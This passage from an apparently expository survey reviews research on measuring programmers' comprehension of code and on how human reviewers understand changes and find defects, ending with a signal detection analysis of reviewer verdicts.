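The study also covered only some of the tasks that a company might choose. Arvan and colleagues left out debugging and maintenance because those take longer to run. They had no recall task, and they kept the code in view so that memory would not affect the answers. No task required deciding whether a method was correct. The study therefore does not show how well the tasks closest to code review would have matched the engineers or one another.

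### Time, correctness and opinion

Direct comparisons of measures are rare. Dunsmore and Roper made one in 2000 and concluded that tasks in which people simulate the code in their heads worked best, which fits the later result for predicting output. They also found that asking people how well they understood the code was a good indicator. Their results were preliminary, and researchers had long doubted self-ratings. Shneiderman called them "dubious but easy to capture" in 1976. The 0.50 and 0.64 in Arvan and colleagues' study fall between these two views, although the students in that study rated the difficulty of code, while Dunsmore and Roper asked readers about their own understanding.

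Other evidence comes from experiments that studied something else but recorded more than one measure. Several of those that Chin and Holmes review tested whether comments make code easier to understand. Börstler and Paech had 104 students read Java code and then fill in lines removed from it. Comments improved the students' readability ratings but not their comprehension scores. Sampaio and Sampaio repeated the experiment with 106 students and found that comments improved comprehension but not readability ratings. In a partial replication by Nielebock and colleagues with 277 participants, people considered the comments helpful but understood the code no better with them.

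Opinions favored comments in the first experiment but test scores did not, and the second experiment found the reverse. All three experiments found a gap between what people thought of the code and how well they did with it. But the direction of the gap changed when others repeated the experiment, so some of it is probably chance, and the results don't establish that opinions err in any particular direction.

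Time and correctness can disagree too. Chin and Holmes list three experiments in which the time people took had no relation to how well they answered. This is to be expected, because people may answer quickly if they see at once what the code does or if they give up and guess, and slowly if they are confused or are checking an unusual input. These differences may cancel out enough in an average over many people to show which code is hard. They don't cancel out for a single person, so a reviewer who approves a change in two minutes may have understood it or may have guessed.

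Most experiments could not have revealed disagreements between skills. Chin and Holmes cite a survey by Oliveira and colleagues, which found that 37% of recent studies asked participants to use only one cognitive skill and 17% recorded only opinions.

### Code length as a confounder

Measures can also agree merely because the code samples differ in length. A 200-line method takes longer to read, trace and summarise than a two-line one, and people will rate it as harder. If an experiment mixes short and long code, almost any two measures will agree about which code is harder, whether or not they draw on the same competency. Length is then a confounder, a third factor that produces a relationship between two others.

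Chin and Holmes analysed 604,000 methods from 49 software projects in five programming languages, comparing length with other properties that researchers have suspected of making code hard to understand. Length accounted for 86% of the variation in how many names a method uses or refers to, and for 71% of the variation in its McCabe complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code. If an experiment finds that people struggle with methods that have many paths, the cause may therefore be the length of those methods.

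Arvan and colleagues avoided this by keeping all eight methods to nearly the same length. Length therefore can't explain the agreement they found between students' times and engineers' opinions, which makes that agreement more impressive. But the result covers only a narrow range of lengths, while the changes that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues saw reviewers handle varied enormously in size.

Controlling for length doesn't make a handful of methods representative. Chin and Holmes found that short Java methods average 235 characters but vary so much that the average length of 16 chosen at random would typically be off by about 43 characters. In the experiments they reviewed, participants saw at most 16 pieces of code each. Two careful experimenters could therefore pick noticeably different code without meaning to, which may be one reason studies of comprehensibility contradict one another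 so often.

Chin and Holmes assumed, without testing any readers, that the code in their sample was comprehensible because it had gone through review, and a reviewer has to understand code to review it properly. To support this assumption, they checked the projects' rules for contributors and counted review comments. The project with the median level of activity had 13,700 comments from 381 reviewers over two years. This evidence shows that people were reviewing the code, and probably that many of them understood a good deal of it. It can't show that the person who approved any given change understood it. Research on whether reviewers understand AI-written code also can't rely on this assumption, because it presupposes the answer.

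### What would show separate competencies

The best-supported distinction is between questions about syntax and questions about what code does. In Arvan and colleagues' study, the methods ranked differently on the two kinds of question, and students' backgrounds predicted their correctness on only one kind. The brain imaging results that Feitelson cites also fit this distinction.

The evidence that tracing and summarising differ is much weaker, and the two could well be a single ability. Ranking by the time students took to predict output put two of the 28 pairs in a different order from the engineers' ranking, and ranking by the time they took to summarise put four in a different order. The two student rankings therefore differ on at most six pairs, so the tau between them is at least 0.57. The same background measures also predicted success on both tasks about equally well.

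They could also be two abilities that the experiment could not separate. Each student answered all the questions about a method in a row, so working out its output may have helped them summarize it, or the other way round. Judging by Bartl and colleagues' trial, some students probably approached both tasks line by line.

Recall, finding bugs and judging correctness seem to be different competencies from these two and from each other, but this is still an inference from what the tasks seem to require. The recall experiments with shuffled code gave mixed results, and neither they nor the studies above compared each person's recall with their ability to summarise code or judge its correctness.

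Weak agreement between two measures would not settle the matter either. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, argue that ratings, times and answers are all inherently noisy, and noise makes measures look less related than they are. There is a standard formula for the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

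Reliability here is the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise. If two tests measure exactly the same ability and each has a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at only 0.5. A researcher who ignored this might wrongly conclude that the tests measure different abilities.

To find out whether tracing and summarising code depend on one ability or two, researchers would need to give the same people several tasks of each kind, each on different code. Suppose everyone does two tracing tasks and two summarising tasks. If all four scores correlate with one another at about 0.6, one general ability would explain the results. If the two tracing scores correlate at 0.6, and so do the two summarising scores, but tracing correlates with summarising at only 0.2, there are probably two abilities. When there are too many scores to compare by eye, researchers can use factor analysis,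 a statistical method for finding clusters of correlated scores. Each cluster is called a factor.

The answer format would have to vary independently of the skill being tested. If all the tracing tasks were multiple choice and all the summaries were free text, two factors might only reflect differences in how good people are at multiple choice and at writing. Timed scores might also form a separate factor, because some people do everything quickly. Researchers could address both problems by testing each skill in at least two formats and recording correctness separately from time.

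Testing this also requires more participants than the studies so far have had. With 34 participants, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation from about zero to nearly 0.6, a range that covers both outcomes described above. Arvan and colleagues published data from 44 students who each answered three kinds of question about eight methods. These data could be used for a rough first check of whether the same students did well on each kind, but they would not settle the question, and they include no judgments of whether code is correct.

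Whether tracing and summarising code are one ability matters in practice to a company designing a quiz for its reviewers. If they are, the company can ask reviewers to predict outputs, which a computer can mark, and learn nearly as much as it would from summaries. If they are separate abilities, some reviewers will pass that quiz without being able to say what the change is for.

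## How experienced reviewers understand a change at work

A quiz can only measure reviewers' understanding if it tests the kinds of understanding they use at work. To identify these, Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched their ten reviewers work over video call. Most of the ten had been recommended as great reviewers. They thought aloud as they reviewed both short and long changes, while the interviewer mostly kept quiet and saved questions for the end.

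The sample was only ten people, deliberately chosen as strong reviewers, so it can show what careful reviewing involves but not how often ordinary reviewers manage it. One participant was also very aware of the observer and may have been more thorough than usual. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) adds observations of a more ordinary group, ten developers at a multinational software company who had between one and 17 years of reviewing experience. Heander sat beside them during 34 real reviews and asked them to explain their work as they would to a new colleague.

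### Gathering context, reading and testing

In 23 of the 25 reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched, the reviewer began by gathering context. Reviewers used the title and description in 21 reviews, the team's issue tracker in 11, and earlier discussion of the change in 10. These sources gave them a first idea of what the change was for, how complicated it would be and what to expect in the code. Reviewers who had already agreed on a solution with the author could shorten or skip this step.

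Heander and colleagues found that reviews began in much the same way. The developers they studied chose a change, found out where it came from and then asked why anyone wanted it, and they rarely went back to an earlier step. The author was part of the context. One developer saw that the author had run a test framework for years and concluded, before reading any code, that the change would probably come with tests.

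The reviewers then chose how to read the code. For changes of up to about 176 lines, they mostly read from the top of the page to the bottom. For larger changes, they often read by difficulty. Some dealt with the easy parts first, such as renamed variables, documentation and automatically generated files, to save their effort for the rest. Others started with what they considered the core of the change and followed the data from there to see where the rest of the code used it.

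Reviewers also split large changes into chunks. A chunk could be a file, a functional area such as the tests, or a commit, which is one saved step in the author's work. On a repeat review, it could be the author's edits in response to the reviewer's comments. Reading in chunks makes it easy to lose sight of the whole, so in two reviews the reviewer finished by reading the entire change from top to bottom.

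The order of reviewers' comments also suggests that many reviewers don't read files in the order listed, which is usually alphabetical in code review tools. In *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), Bouraffa and colleagues found that comments on GitHub departed from alphabetical order in 44.6% of cases. Reviewers often started with the largest edits, the files closest to the description, or the tests. This is only indirect evidence about reading, because people can read in one order and comment in another.

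Reviewers tested the change as well as reading it in only four of the 25 reviews, although testing was the most direct way to find out what the code did. They ran functions and compared the output with what they expected, started the whole system with the change applied, tried out a new screen, or investigated an automated check that had failed.

Reviewers stopped when they had checked the parts they thought necessary and understood the change as well as they wanted to. Some stopped because they ran out of time or energy, or because further comments no longer seemed worth making.

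### How much of a change reviewers try to understand

Even these reviewers did not always aim to understand everything. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues describe four scopes of review:

- In a full review, the reviewer reaches a complete understanding of the change.
- In a focused review, they look at particular aspects, such as the area they know best or whether the overall reasoning holds together.
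- In a partial review, they read some sections and leave others, sometimes because they stop early.
- In a shallow review, they understand the change only superficially and base their judgement on something else, such as passing tests or the expertise of another reviewer.

One team lead explained the last of these: "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI." (PR means pull request, and CI means continuous integration, the automated checks.) Another participant said they had reviewed only part of a change because all of it would not fit into their head.

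A narrow scope can be sensible. Reviewers often expect to see a change again, and one said that a question had to be answered before they approved, but not necessarily that day. A reviewer who doesn't follow a piece of code may also know that a colleague will examine it more deeply, so the group can understand a change that no single member does. This works only if somebody does examine it more deeply. Two reviewers could each approve a change because they assume the other has the expertise, and the record would still show two approvals.

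Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues did not report how many reviews had each scope, but their list of verdicts shows how approval varied with size.

| Lines added and removed | Reviews | Approved | Changes requested | Comments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 41 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 55 to 250 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 363 to 34,520 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the five approvals were for changes of 41 lines or fewer. The fifth was for a 421-line change that the reviewer had already reviewed at least once. These observations therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how experienced people read large changes, but very little about what they understand when they approve one.

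The four small approvals are more relevant than they might seem, because small changes are common. The median change in the 25 reviews had 176 lines, partly because the researchers wanted long reviews as well as short ones. Sadowski and colleagues analysed 9 million reviewed changes at Google for *Modern Code Review* (2018) and found a median of 24 lines. An experienced reviewer could plausibly understand all of a 24-line change to a system they knew well.

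Approval was far more common at the company that Heander and colleagues visited. Its reviewers vote from −2 to +2, and a change needs a total of at least +2 before anyone can merge it. A +1 means the change looks good but someone else should approve it too. About three quarters of the 34 reviews ended in a positive vote. Eleven ended in +2, and none of those took longer than 17 minutes.

Many positive votes came with comments that the reviewer wanted the author to deal with, so the reviewer had approved the final code before it was written. The developers said that their teams trusted one another, and that making a colleague wait for a second look at a small correction was a waste of time. The tool blocks merging until someone marks every comment as resolved, but the author can do that.

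Heander's developers approved more of the changes they reviewed, but this doesn't show that they understood them better. An approval rate depends on a team's customs and tools as well as on what its reviewers think of the code. Reviewers who read the same code the same way could record "changes requested" on one team and "+1 with comments" on the other.

### The mental model of a change

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues adapted Letovsky's account of the mental model to describe what a full understanding of a change would include. The model has three parts, which they call layers. The specification layer holds the goals of the change, the implementation layer holds what the code does and which parts of the system it alters, and the annotation layer links the two.

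In the online shop's change, the specification is that an order of exactly £50 gets free delivery. The implementation is that the code adds up the prices and sets the delivery charge to zero if the sum is at least 50. The annotation is that the developer replaced `>` with `>=` so that orders of exactly £50 would get free delivery.

Gaps in the annotation layer can reveal faults that a reviewer would miss by studying either of the other layers alone. Suppose the same pull request also changes how the shop rounds prices. The reviewer may understand the rounding but be unable to connect it to any goal, which is a good reason to ask the author about it. Or suppose the managers also wanted the basket page to announce free delivery at £50. A reviewer who tries to match each goal to some code will find none for this one. Rereading the submitted code would not reveal the omission, because none of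 the lines is wrong.

Reviewers filled in the layers by reading both top-down and bottom-up. When the context was good, they could sketch all three layers before reading any code, and then only had to confirm the sketch by reading it. One reviewer saw from a change's title that it would count a certain kind of database access, and correctly guessed that it would keep a count for each request and write it to a log.

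Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues call this kind of sketch the expected model, and found that reviewers compared the actual change with it. Some reviewers also imagined an ideal model, the best version of the change they could think of. The researchers borrowed both comparisons from a psychological theory about the distress people feel when they fall short of what they or others expect and want them to be.

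The two comparisons can lead to different verdicts. A reviewer of the shop's change might expect a comparison with 50 and a test for an order of exactly £50. A change with both matches the expected model, but the reviewer might still prefer the shop to store the number 50 in one place under a clear name, so that it is easy to find when the threshold next changes. Reviewers often accept such departures from the ideal. One reviewer accepted a solution because it solved the problem without making later work harder, though they did not think it was the better one.

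When code differs from what a reviewer expected, the reviewer needs an explanation, because either the code or the expectation must be wrong. Reviewers tend to stop investigating once the code matches their expectation. One said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see," and then approved the change. How strongly a match suggests that the code is correct depends on where the expectation came from. A reviewer who attended the meeting where the managers explained the £50 rule has a source of information besides the pull request. But another reviewer said that when the team had agreed on a solution in advance, they did not need to challenge it so much. If the team had misunderstood the managers, the code would match everyone's expectation and still be wrong.

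### The competencies a review draws on

Reviewers traced code to build the implementation layer. One developer in Heander's study was puzzled by a piece of code that could receive a time limit, and followed the limit from function to function until they found the step that used it. The same developer liked to start a review at "the top of the call stack", the function that calls the others, to read the code in the order it runs. Reviewers have to choose the inputs themselves, unlike participants who predict output in an experiment.

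Summarising belongs mainly to the specification layer. When a colleague's change seemed to have grown beyond its original purpose, one developer asked, "What are we trying to solve here, really?" Six of the ten reviewers in the study by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues also summarised as they read, working through a piece of code and remarking that it made sense. They had presumably found a purpose for the code, but because they did not have to state that purpose, neither they nor anyone else could check whether it was the right one.

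Experienced reviewers relied heavily on their memory of how the system fits together, which conventions the team follows and how their colleagues tend to work. One reviewer went through changes quickly, hardly stopping to think, and explained that they checked every change to that project and knew its code extremely well. Recall experiments test whether people can reproduce code they have read, which reviewers seldom need to do because the code is still on the screen.

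The `last_n` function shows how different these kinds of memory can be. Anyone can memorise its two lines. Someone who has worked on the shop for years may remember that customers can set the number of past orders on their page to 0, and so recognise that an oddity of Python is a fault worth reporting. They could remember this without being able to write out a single line of the shop's code.

Reviewers need to keep a partial mental model of the change as they read, and they lose it easily. When the developers in Heander's study were interrupted during a review, they started again from the beginning about a third of the time, even if they had already read some of the code. One said the second reading was faster but still necessary.

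Much of what reviewers did went beyond understanding the code. Heander and colleagues divided their transcripts into 1,159 segments and classified the question behind each. Developers were evaluating the details of the code in 315 segments and trying to understand them in 297. In another 179, they were deciding what to do next, such as opening another file, running the code or asking the author. Questions about understanding the code, its context or its rationale made up slightly less than half of the segments. These are counts of what people said aloud, so they don't measure how long each activity took or how hard it was.

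Participants in the six experimental tasks compared earlier don't decide what to read next, because the experimenter has already decided. For a reviewer with thirty files open, this decision may matter most, because someone who traces and summarises code well can still miss a fault by spending their time in the wrong file.

The skills a reviewer uses before approving a change depend on the scope of the review. In a full review, the reviewer traces the code, summarises it and judges whether it is correct, relying on knowledge of the system and hardly at all on recall of the text. A focused review may involve only some of these skills. In a shallow review, the reviewer may use none of them and read only the title, even if they have all the skills and would do well on any quiz.

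### Reviewing and comprehending in a brain scanner

If reviewing code involves more than comprehending it, the two tasks might produce different brain activity. Floyd, Santander and Weimer tested this in *Decoding the representation of code in the brain* (2017). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow and oxygen use as an indirect sign of brain activity, and analysed scans of 29 University of Virginia students who did three kinds of task.

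In the comprehension task, students saw some code with a statement about it and decided whether the statement was true. In the code review task, they saw a real pull request from GitHub, including its description, and accepted or rejected it. In the prose review task, they accepted or rejected edits to English prose. They had up to 60 seconds for each code item and 30 for each prose item. Each pull request had at most two files and ten modified lines.

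For each student, Floyd and colleagues trained a program to distinguish two of the tasks by the student's pattern of brain activity. They trained it on three of the four scanning runs and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each run had served as the test. They scored the program by its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two tasks, so guessing would score 50%.

The program distinguished comprehension from prose review with a median accuracy of 79%, and code review from prose review with 71%. It was less accurate at distinguishing code review from comprehension, at about 62%. That is significantly better than chance, but more than a third of the identifications were still wrong. The results suggest that the two code tasks produce similar activity with some consistent difference.

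It is less clear what the difference consists of. Floyd and colleagues reasoned that review might be comprehension followed by a judgement, in which case comparing the two tasks would isolate the judgement. But the review items also contained an English description and coloured markings for added and removed lines, so the program may have detected students reading English or comparing two versions of the code. The comprehension task also required students to judge whether the statement was true.

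The experiment doesn't show whether people who are good at one task are good at the other. A company would need to know this before using a comprehension quiz to assess reviewers. The experiment also left out most of what the observers saw at work. Floyd and colleagues point out that real reviews can include a conversation with the author, and a minute in a scanner leaves little time to search for context.

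### What changes between the experiment and the workplace

Comprehension experiments differ from real reviews in several ways, and the differences bias the results in opposite directions.

The most obvious difference is the amount of code. The methods Arvan and colleagues showed their students had about 20 lines each. In the 25 observed reviews, the largest change was mostly a generated file, and the next largest had 3,888 lines. Feitelson explains that experimenters keep code short partly so that a session lasts no more than an hour, and sometimes only 10 or 15 minutes. There are exceptions, such as an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which graduate students modified programs of about 100,000 lines.

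Nearly everyone given 20 lines of code and a question to answer reads all the code, but a good reviewer of a 2,000-line change may read a quarter of it and rely on the tests for the rest. Experiments on short code measure how well people understand code they have read, so the results overstate how well reviewers understand large changes.

Experimenters also prefer self-contained code, often from general-purpose libraries, because real code relies on knowledge that participants don't have. Self-contained code removes one of a reviewer's main difficulties, finding out how a change affects the rest of the system, but also one of the main advantages of reviewers who know their system well. Experiments could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well reviewers understand changes at work, depending on how long the reviewers have worked on the project.

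Experiments understate what experienced reviewers can do because of who takes part in them. According to Arvan and colleagues, about 90% of comprehension studies between 2010 and 2019 included students. Eye-tracking research they cite found that novices tend to read code in the order it appears, whereas experts jump to the parts that matter for the program's purpose. Students who see a function for the first time also cannot compare it with what years of work on the same system would lead them to expect.

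Feitelson notes that comprehension builds gradually and that a short experiment can capture at most one step of it. In nine of the 25 reviews, the reviewer had already seen the change. A reviewer might score badly on a quiz after the first round and well after the third, and only the later score would matter for the approval.

In a real review, the author can explain an odd line within minutes. Reviewers in an experiment usually have no author to ask, so the experiment will understate what a reviewer knows by the end of a real review. Reviewers learn less from asking if they simply take the author's word. For example, if a reviewer asks whether the code's handling of an order of exactly £50 is intended, the answer "Yes, that's deliberate" may settle the question without the reviewer learning why the code is right.

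Finally, experimenters ask questions that have known answers, and participants can tell from the question what to look for. Reviewers at work have to decide that for themselves, and most of the changes they read have no serious fault. Someone who could answer any particular question about a change may never think to ask the one that matters, so experiments also overstate understanding in this way.

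There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. A student's score on 20 unfamiliar lines probably underestimates how well a ten-year veteran understands 20 lines of a familiar system, but it may greatly overestimate how well the same veteran understands a 2,000-line change that arrives late in the day.

### Files at the end of the list

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that preserved more of the open search. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change made up of five short Java files as they normally would. They did not mention that two of the files contained defects.

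One defect was the same kind of error as the shop's £50 mistake. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got nothing. The other defect was a missing instruction in the shipping cost calculation, which made the program add a second surcharge to orders from the UK. The researchers put one defect in the first file and the other in the last, and swapped them for about half the participants.

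When the discount error was in the first file, 34 of 56 people found it (61%). When it was in the last file, 18 of 50 did (36%). Fregnan and colleagues express the difference in odds, which are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who did not:

(18 / 32) ÷ (34 / 22) = 0.56 ÷ 1.55 = 0.36

The odds of finding the error were 64% lower when it came last. If position had no effect, a difference this large would occur in only about one in 90 experiments.

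Of the participants who saw the shipping defect first, 52% found it, compared with 43% of those who saw it last. This difference is in the same direction as for the other defect, but it could easily be chance, and the experiment was too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. Position may matter more for some defects than for others, but two defects are too few to determine which.

Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which suggests that they gave the later file less attention. Fregnan and colleagues then revealed the defects and asked participants whether file position had affected their chances of finding them. For each defect, about three quarters said no. Reviewers may therefore be unaware of the effect of file position when they rate their own thoroughness.

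Even this experiment probably makes reviewers look better than they are. Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review, which is a reasonable way to remove those who were not really taking part. But 18 of the 34 real reviews that Heander and colleagues timed took less than ten minutes, and some of those reviewers left no comments either. Some of those changes were no doubt very small, but the experiment provides little evidence about quick reviews.

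Fregnan and colleagues also found that files listed later received fewer comments in pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. This held when they allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether a file was a test. They needed to allow for tests because these tend to come late in the alphabetical order and attract fewer comments wherever they appear. Reviewers' attention may fade as they work down the list. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest another explanation, that reviewers stop on purpose once they feel they have said enough.

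In real projects, it is harder to tell whether reviewers miss more defects in later files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next pull request to modify each file was a bug fix. This was true for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. Across all files, the correlation between position and later bug fixes was only 0.02.

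That small association could have other causes. A file can only be thirtieth in a pull request with at least thirty files, so the effect of position is mixed up with the effect of size. The measure of bugs is also very broad. It identifies fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the developers' notes, and counts a file as having had a hidden bug if the next pull request to touch it included a fix to that file, even if the bug had been there for years. By this measure more than half of all the files were faulty, which makes a real difference between positions hard to detect.

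Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. They warn against treating comments as a measure of how well reviewers have checked the code. A file may have no comments because the reviewer read it closely and found nothing wrong, or because the reviewer stopped before reaching it.

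## Whether understanding code predicts finding its defects

People who work on code review generally assume that reviewers who understand a change better will find more of its defects. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite earlier research that identifies comprehension as the most important competency for a reviewer. If the assumption is right, a company could use a comprehension quiz to estimate how many defects its reviewers miss.

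Understanding code may not predict finding its defects, because readers can spot some faults with little understanding and will miss others if they don't know what the code is required to do. To test whether it does, researchers have to measure both how well each person understands the code and how many defects that person finds.

### Inspecting code and then modifying it

Alastair Dunsmore studied inspections, in which people read a document, list its defects and often meet to agree on the list. Inspections were a more formal predecessor of today's code review. Dunsmore (1999), in *The Role of Comprehension in Object-Oriented Code Inspections*, quoted the view that "you cannot inspect what you cannot understand", but noted that there was little evidence for it. Simple techniques might find just as many defects without much understanding.

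*The role of comprehension in software inspection* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2000) reported two experiments whose results indicated that comprehension and inspection were related, but concluded that further work was needed to determine how. Dunsmore's thesis, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002), still described a close relationship between the two as an assumption, though one with support from other researchers.

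McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues (2008), in *Checklist Based Reading's Influence on a Developer's Understanding*, measured how well ten students found defects in code and how well they understood it. The students first had 30 minutes to inspect a Java class that stored a navigator's positions. The class had 126 executable lines and 12 defects planted by the researchers. The students then had another 30 minutes to make the class record altitude as well, which took 37 modifications in the researchers' own solution. Modifying code is one of the oldest tasks used to measure comprehension, so the modification score can serve as a measure of how well each student understood the class.

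On average, the students found 4.6 of the defects and made 22.5 of the modifications. The correlation between the two scores was 0.56, which suggests a fairly strong relationship, but with only ten students the true correlation could be from about −0.1 to nearly 0.9.

It is also unclear what the correlation would mean if it were real. Some modifications gave correct results only if the student also repaired a defect, so finding defects helped directly with the modification task. Looking for defects may also have taught the students how the class worked, in which case inspection led to understanding rather than the reverse. The students thought so themselves. All those included in the correlation said the inspection had helped them make the changes, as did one student whom the researchers had left out for finding no defects.

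A single gap in a student's knowledge could lower both scores. No student noticed that the code tested whether two decimal numbers were exactly equal, which often fails because computers round them. To add altitude properly, students had to create a tolerance for comparing decimals, and this was one of the least common modifications. A student who had never heard of the rounding problem would probably miss the defect and leave out the tolerance, however well they understood the rest of the code.

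### Working memory and defects spread across the code

A larger experiment tested the narrower idea that reviewers find more defects if they can keep more in mind at once. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, nearly all professional developers, review three changes to a text editor. The first change showed 31 lines of new code and the others 233 and 490. The three changes contained 22 defects, most of which the researchers had added. Participants had no time limit. Afterwards, 45 of them took a working memory test in which they memorised letters while doing sums.

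Baum and colleagues distinguished defects that a reader can see in one place from delocalised defects, which a reader finds by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. In the smallest change, for example, a new function moved a column from one position to another. Its definition listed the old position first and the new one second, but the line that called it supplied them in the opposite order. Each piece of code looks correct on its own, so a reviewer has to remember the order in one while reading the other.

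People with better working memories tended to find more of the delocalised defects (Kendall's tau = 0.24). If you picked two participants at random, ignoring ties, the one with the better memory would have found more of these defects about 62% of the time. Memory made no visible difference for the other defects (tau = −0.01). A weaker memory seemed to limit how many delocalised defects a person could find, but a strong one didn't guarantee success, since some people with excellent memory scores found few.

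The time participants spent reviewing predicted the total number of defects they found better than memory did (tau = 0.35 for time), and each additional quarter of an hour was associated with about one more defect found. In the earlier comparison of measures, professionals also took longer than students to understand code and did better. But Baum and colleagues did not assign people to work quickly or slowly. Motivated people may both spend longer and look harder, so the result doesn't show that a hurried reviewer would find more defects by slowing down.

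For a company considering a quiz, the most useful result is that reviewers who found a defect in a small change often missed the same kind of defect in a large one. The 490-line change contained two defects of the same kind as the swapped positions in the 31-line change. Of the 25 people who reviewed the large change straight after the small one, 19 had found the swap in the small change. Only nine of those 19 found the first swap in the large change, and none of the other six did. Catching the mistake in 31 lines therefore looked necessary for catching it in 490, but not sufficient. A quiz based on short pieces of code would have passed all 19, including the ten who missed the first swap in the large change.

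Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large change overloaded participants or led them to put less effort into each line. The small change always came first, so tiredness may have contributed. Participants spent less time on their third review than on their second (21 minutes on average, against 30) and found fewer defects in it. But the gap between the small and large changes was about as wide for people who saw the 490-line change second as for those who saw it third, so tiredness is unlikely to be the main cause.

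The same experiment measured comprehension directly by asking reviewers a few questions about each change after the review. Baum and colleagues used the answers to compare different ways of ordering the code on the page. One group reviewed two large changes, one in a helpful order and the other in an unhelpful order. They answered 67% of the questions correctly and found 9.1 defects an hour with the helpful order, compared with 57% and 6.3 with the unhelpful one. A second group reviewed code in two orders that both mixed up the files, and did slightly worse on both measures with the order that was supposed to be better.

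Understanding and detection moved together in both groups, which is consistent with a link between them. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and group averages don't show whether the individuals who understood more also found more. The researchers' table of correlations covers 14 variables but omits the comprehension score. They published their data, so someone could calculate the missing correlation.

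### Where reviewers look

Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long, which helps distinguish a reviewer who never reached a faulty line from one who read it and saw nothing wrong. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking experiments. In 2006, Uwano and colleagues noticed that reviewers tended to read all of the code before going back to particular lines, and that those who spent too little time on the first reading took longer to find the defect. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012, and participants who spent longer on the first reading found the defect sooner.

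One explanation is that the first reading gives people an overall understanding of the code, which helps them decide where to look for defects. That would support the idea that comprehension helps reviewers find defects, particularly the overall comprehension that summaries are meant to test. But both experiments recorded eye movements without measuring what people understood, and careful people may simply be better at both the first reading and the search for defects.

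*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chandrika and colleagues found a correlation between the time reviewers spent looking at buggy lines and the number of bugs they found. Looking longer may help reviewers find bugs, but people also stare at a line because they have just noticed something wrong with it. To separate the two, a researcher would have to count only the time before the reviewer first showed any sign of suspicion, and that moment is hard to identify.

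Attention can change what reviewers catch even if their ability to understand code stays the same. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment on reading order. Reviewers who read the tests before the code under test found more of the defects in the tests and the same proportion of the defects in the code. Reading order is unlikely to have changed their ability to understand code, so they probably found more because they paid more attention to the tests.

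### Scoring a reviewer's verdicts

All of these studies scored people by the defects they found or by how quickly they found them. A fair score also has to count false alarms.

In this invented example, two reviewers each judge the same 100 changes, ten of which are faulty. Reviewer A rejects changes more readily than reviewer B.

| | Faulty changes caught (of 10) | Faulty changes let through | Sound changes wrongly rejected (of 90) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
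|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8 | 2 | 18 | 80 |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 92 |
| Approving everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Reviewer B is right more often than reviewer A but lets through three times as many faults. Someone who approved every change without reading it would be right 90 times, ten more than A. The share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor measure of oversight when most changes are sound, because it mostly reflects how many sound changes a reviewer approves.

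Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say "yes". Applied to code review, the theory assumes that each change arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty changes arouse more on average than sound ones, but both vary, so some sound changes look worse than some faulty ones. Reviewers reject a change when their suspicion passes a threshold.

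Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of change, then

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

Reviewer A has a detection rate of 8/10, or 0.8, and a false alarm rate of 18/90, or 0.2, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. Reviewer B has a detection rate of 0.4 and a false alarm rate of 2/90, or 0.022, which gives a d′ of −0.25 + 2.01, or about 1.8. The two are almost equally good at telling faulty changes from sound ones and differ mainly in their thresholds. A rejects a change when A's suspicion of it reaches 0.84 standard deviations above the average for sound changes, while B's threshold is 2.01. If B adopted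 A's threshold, B would catch about eight of the faults and wrongly reject 18 sound changes, as A does.

A company that wants B to catch more faults would probably do better to ask B to reject more readily than to send B on a course about reading code, provided it can accept the extra false alarms. Compared with B, A stops four more faults and wrongly rejects 16 more sound changes. A's threshold is therefore better if a missed fault does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is probably true for a payment system but not for the colour of a button.

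With only ten faulty changes, these scores are very rough. If A had caught six instead of eight, A's d′ would have been 1.1. Ranking two real reviewers with any confidence would take far more than 100 ordinary changes.

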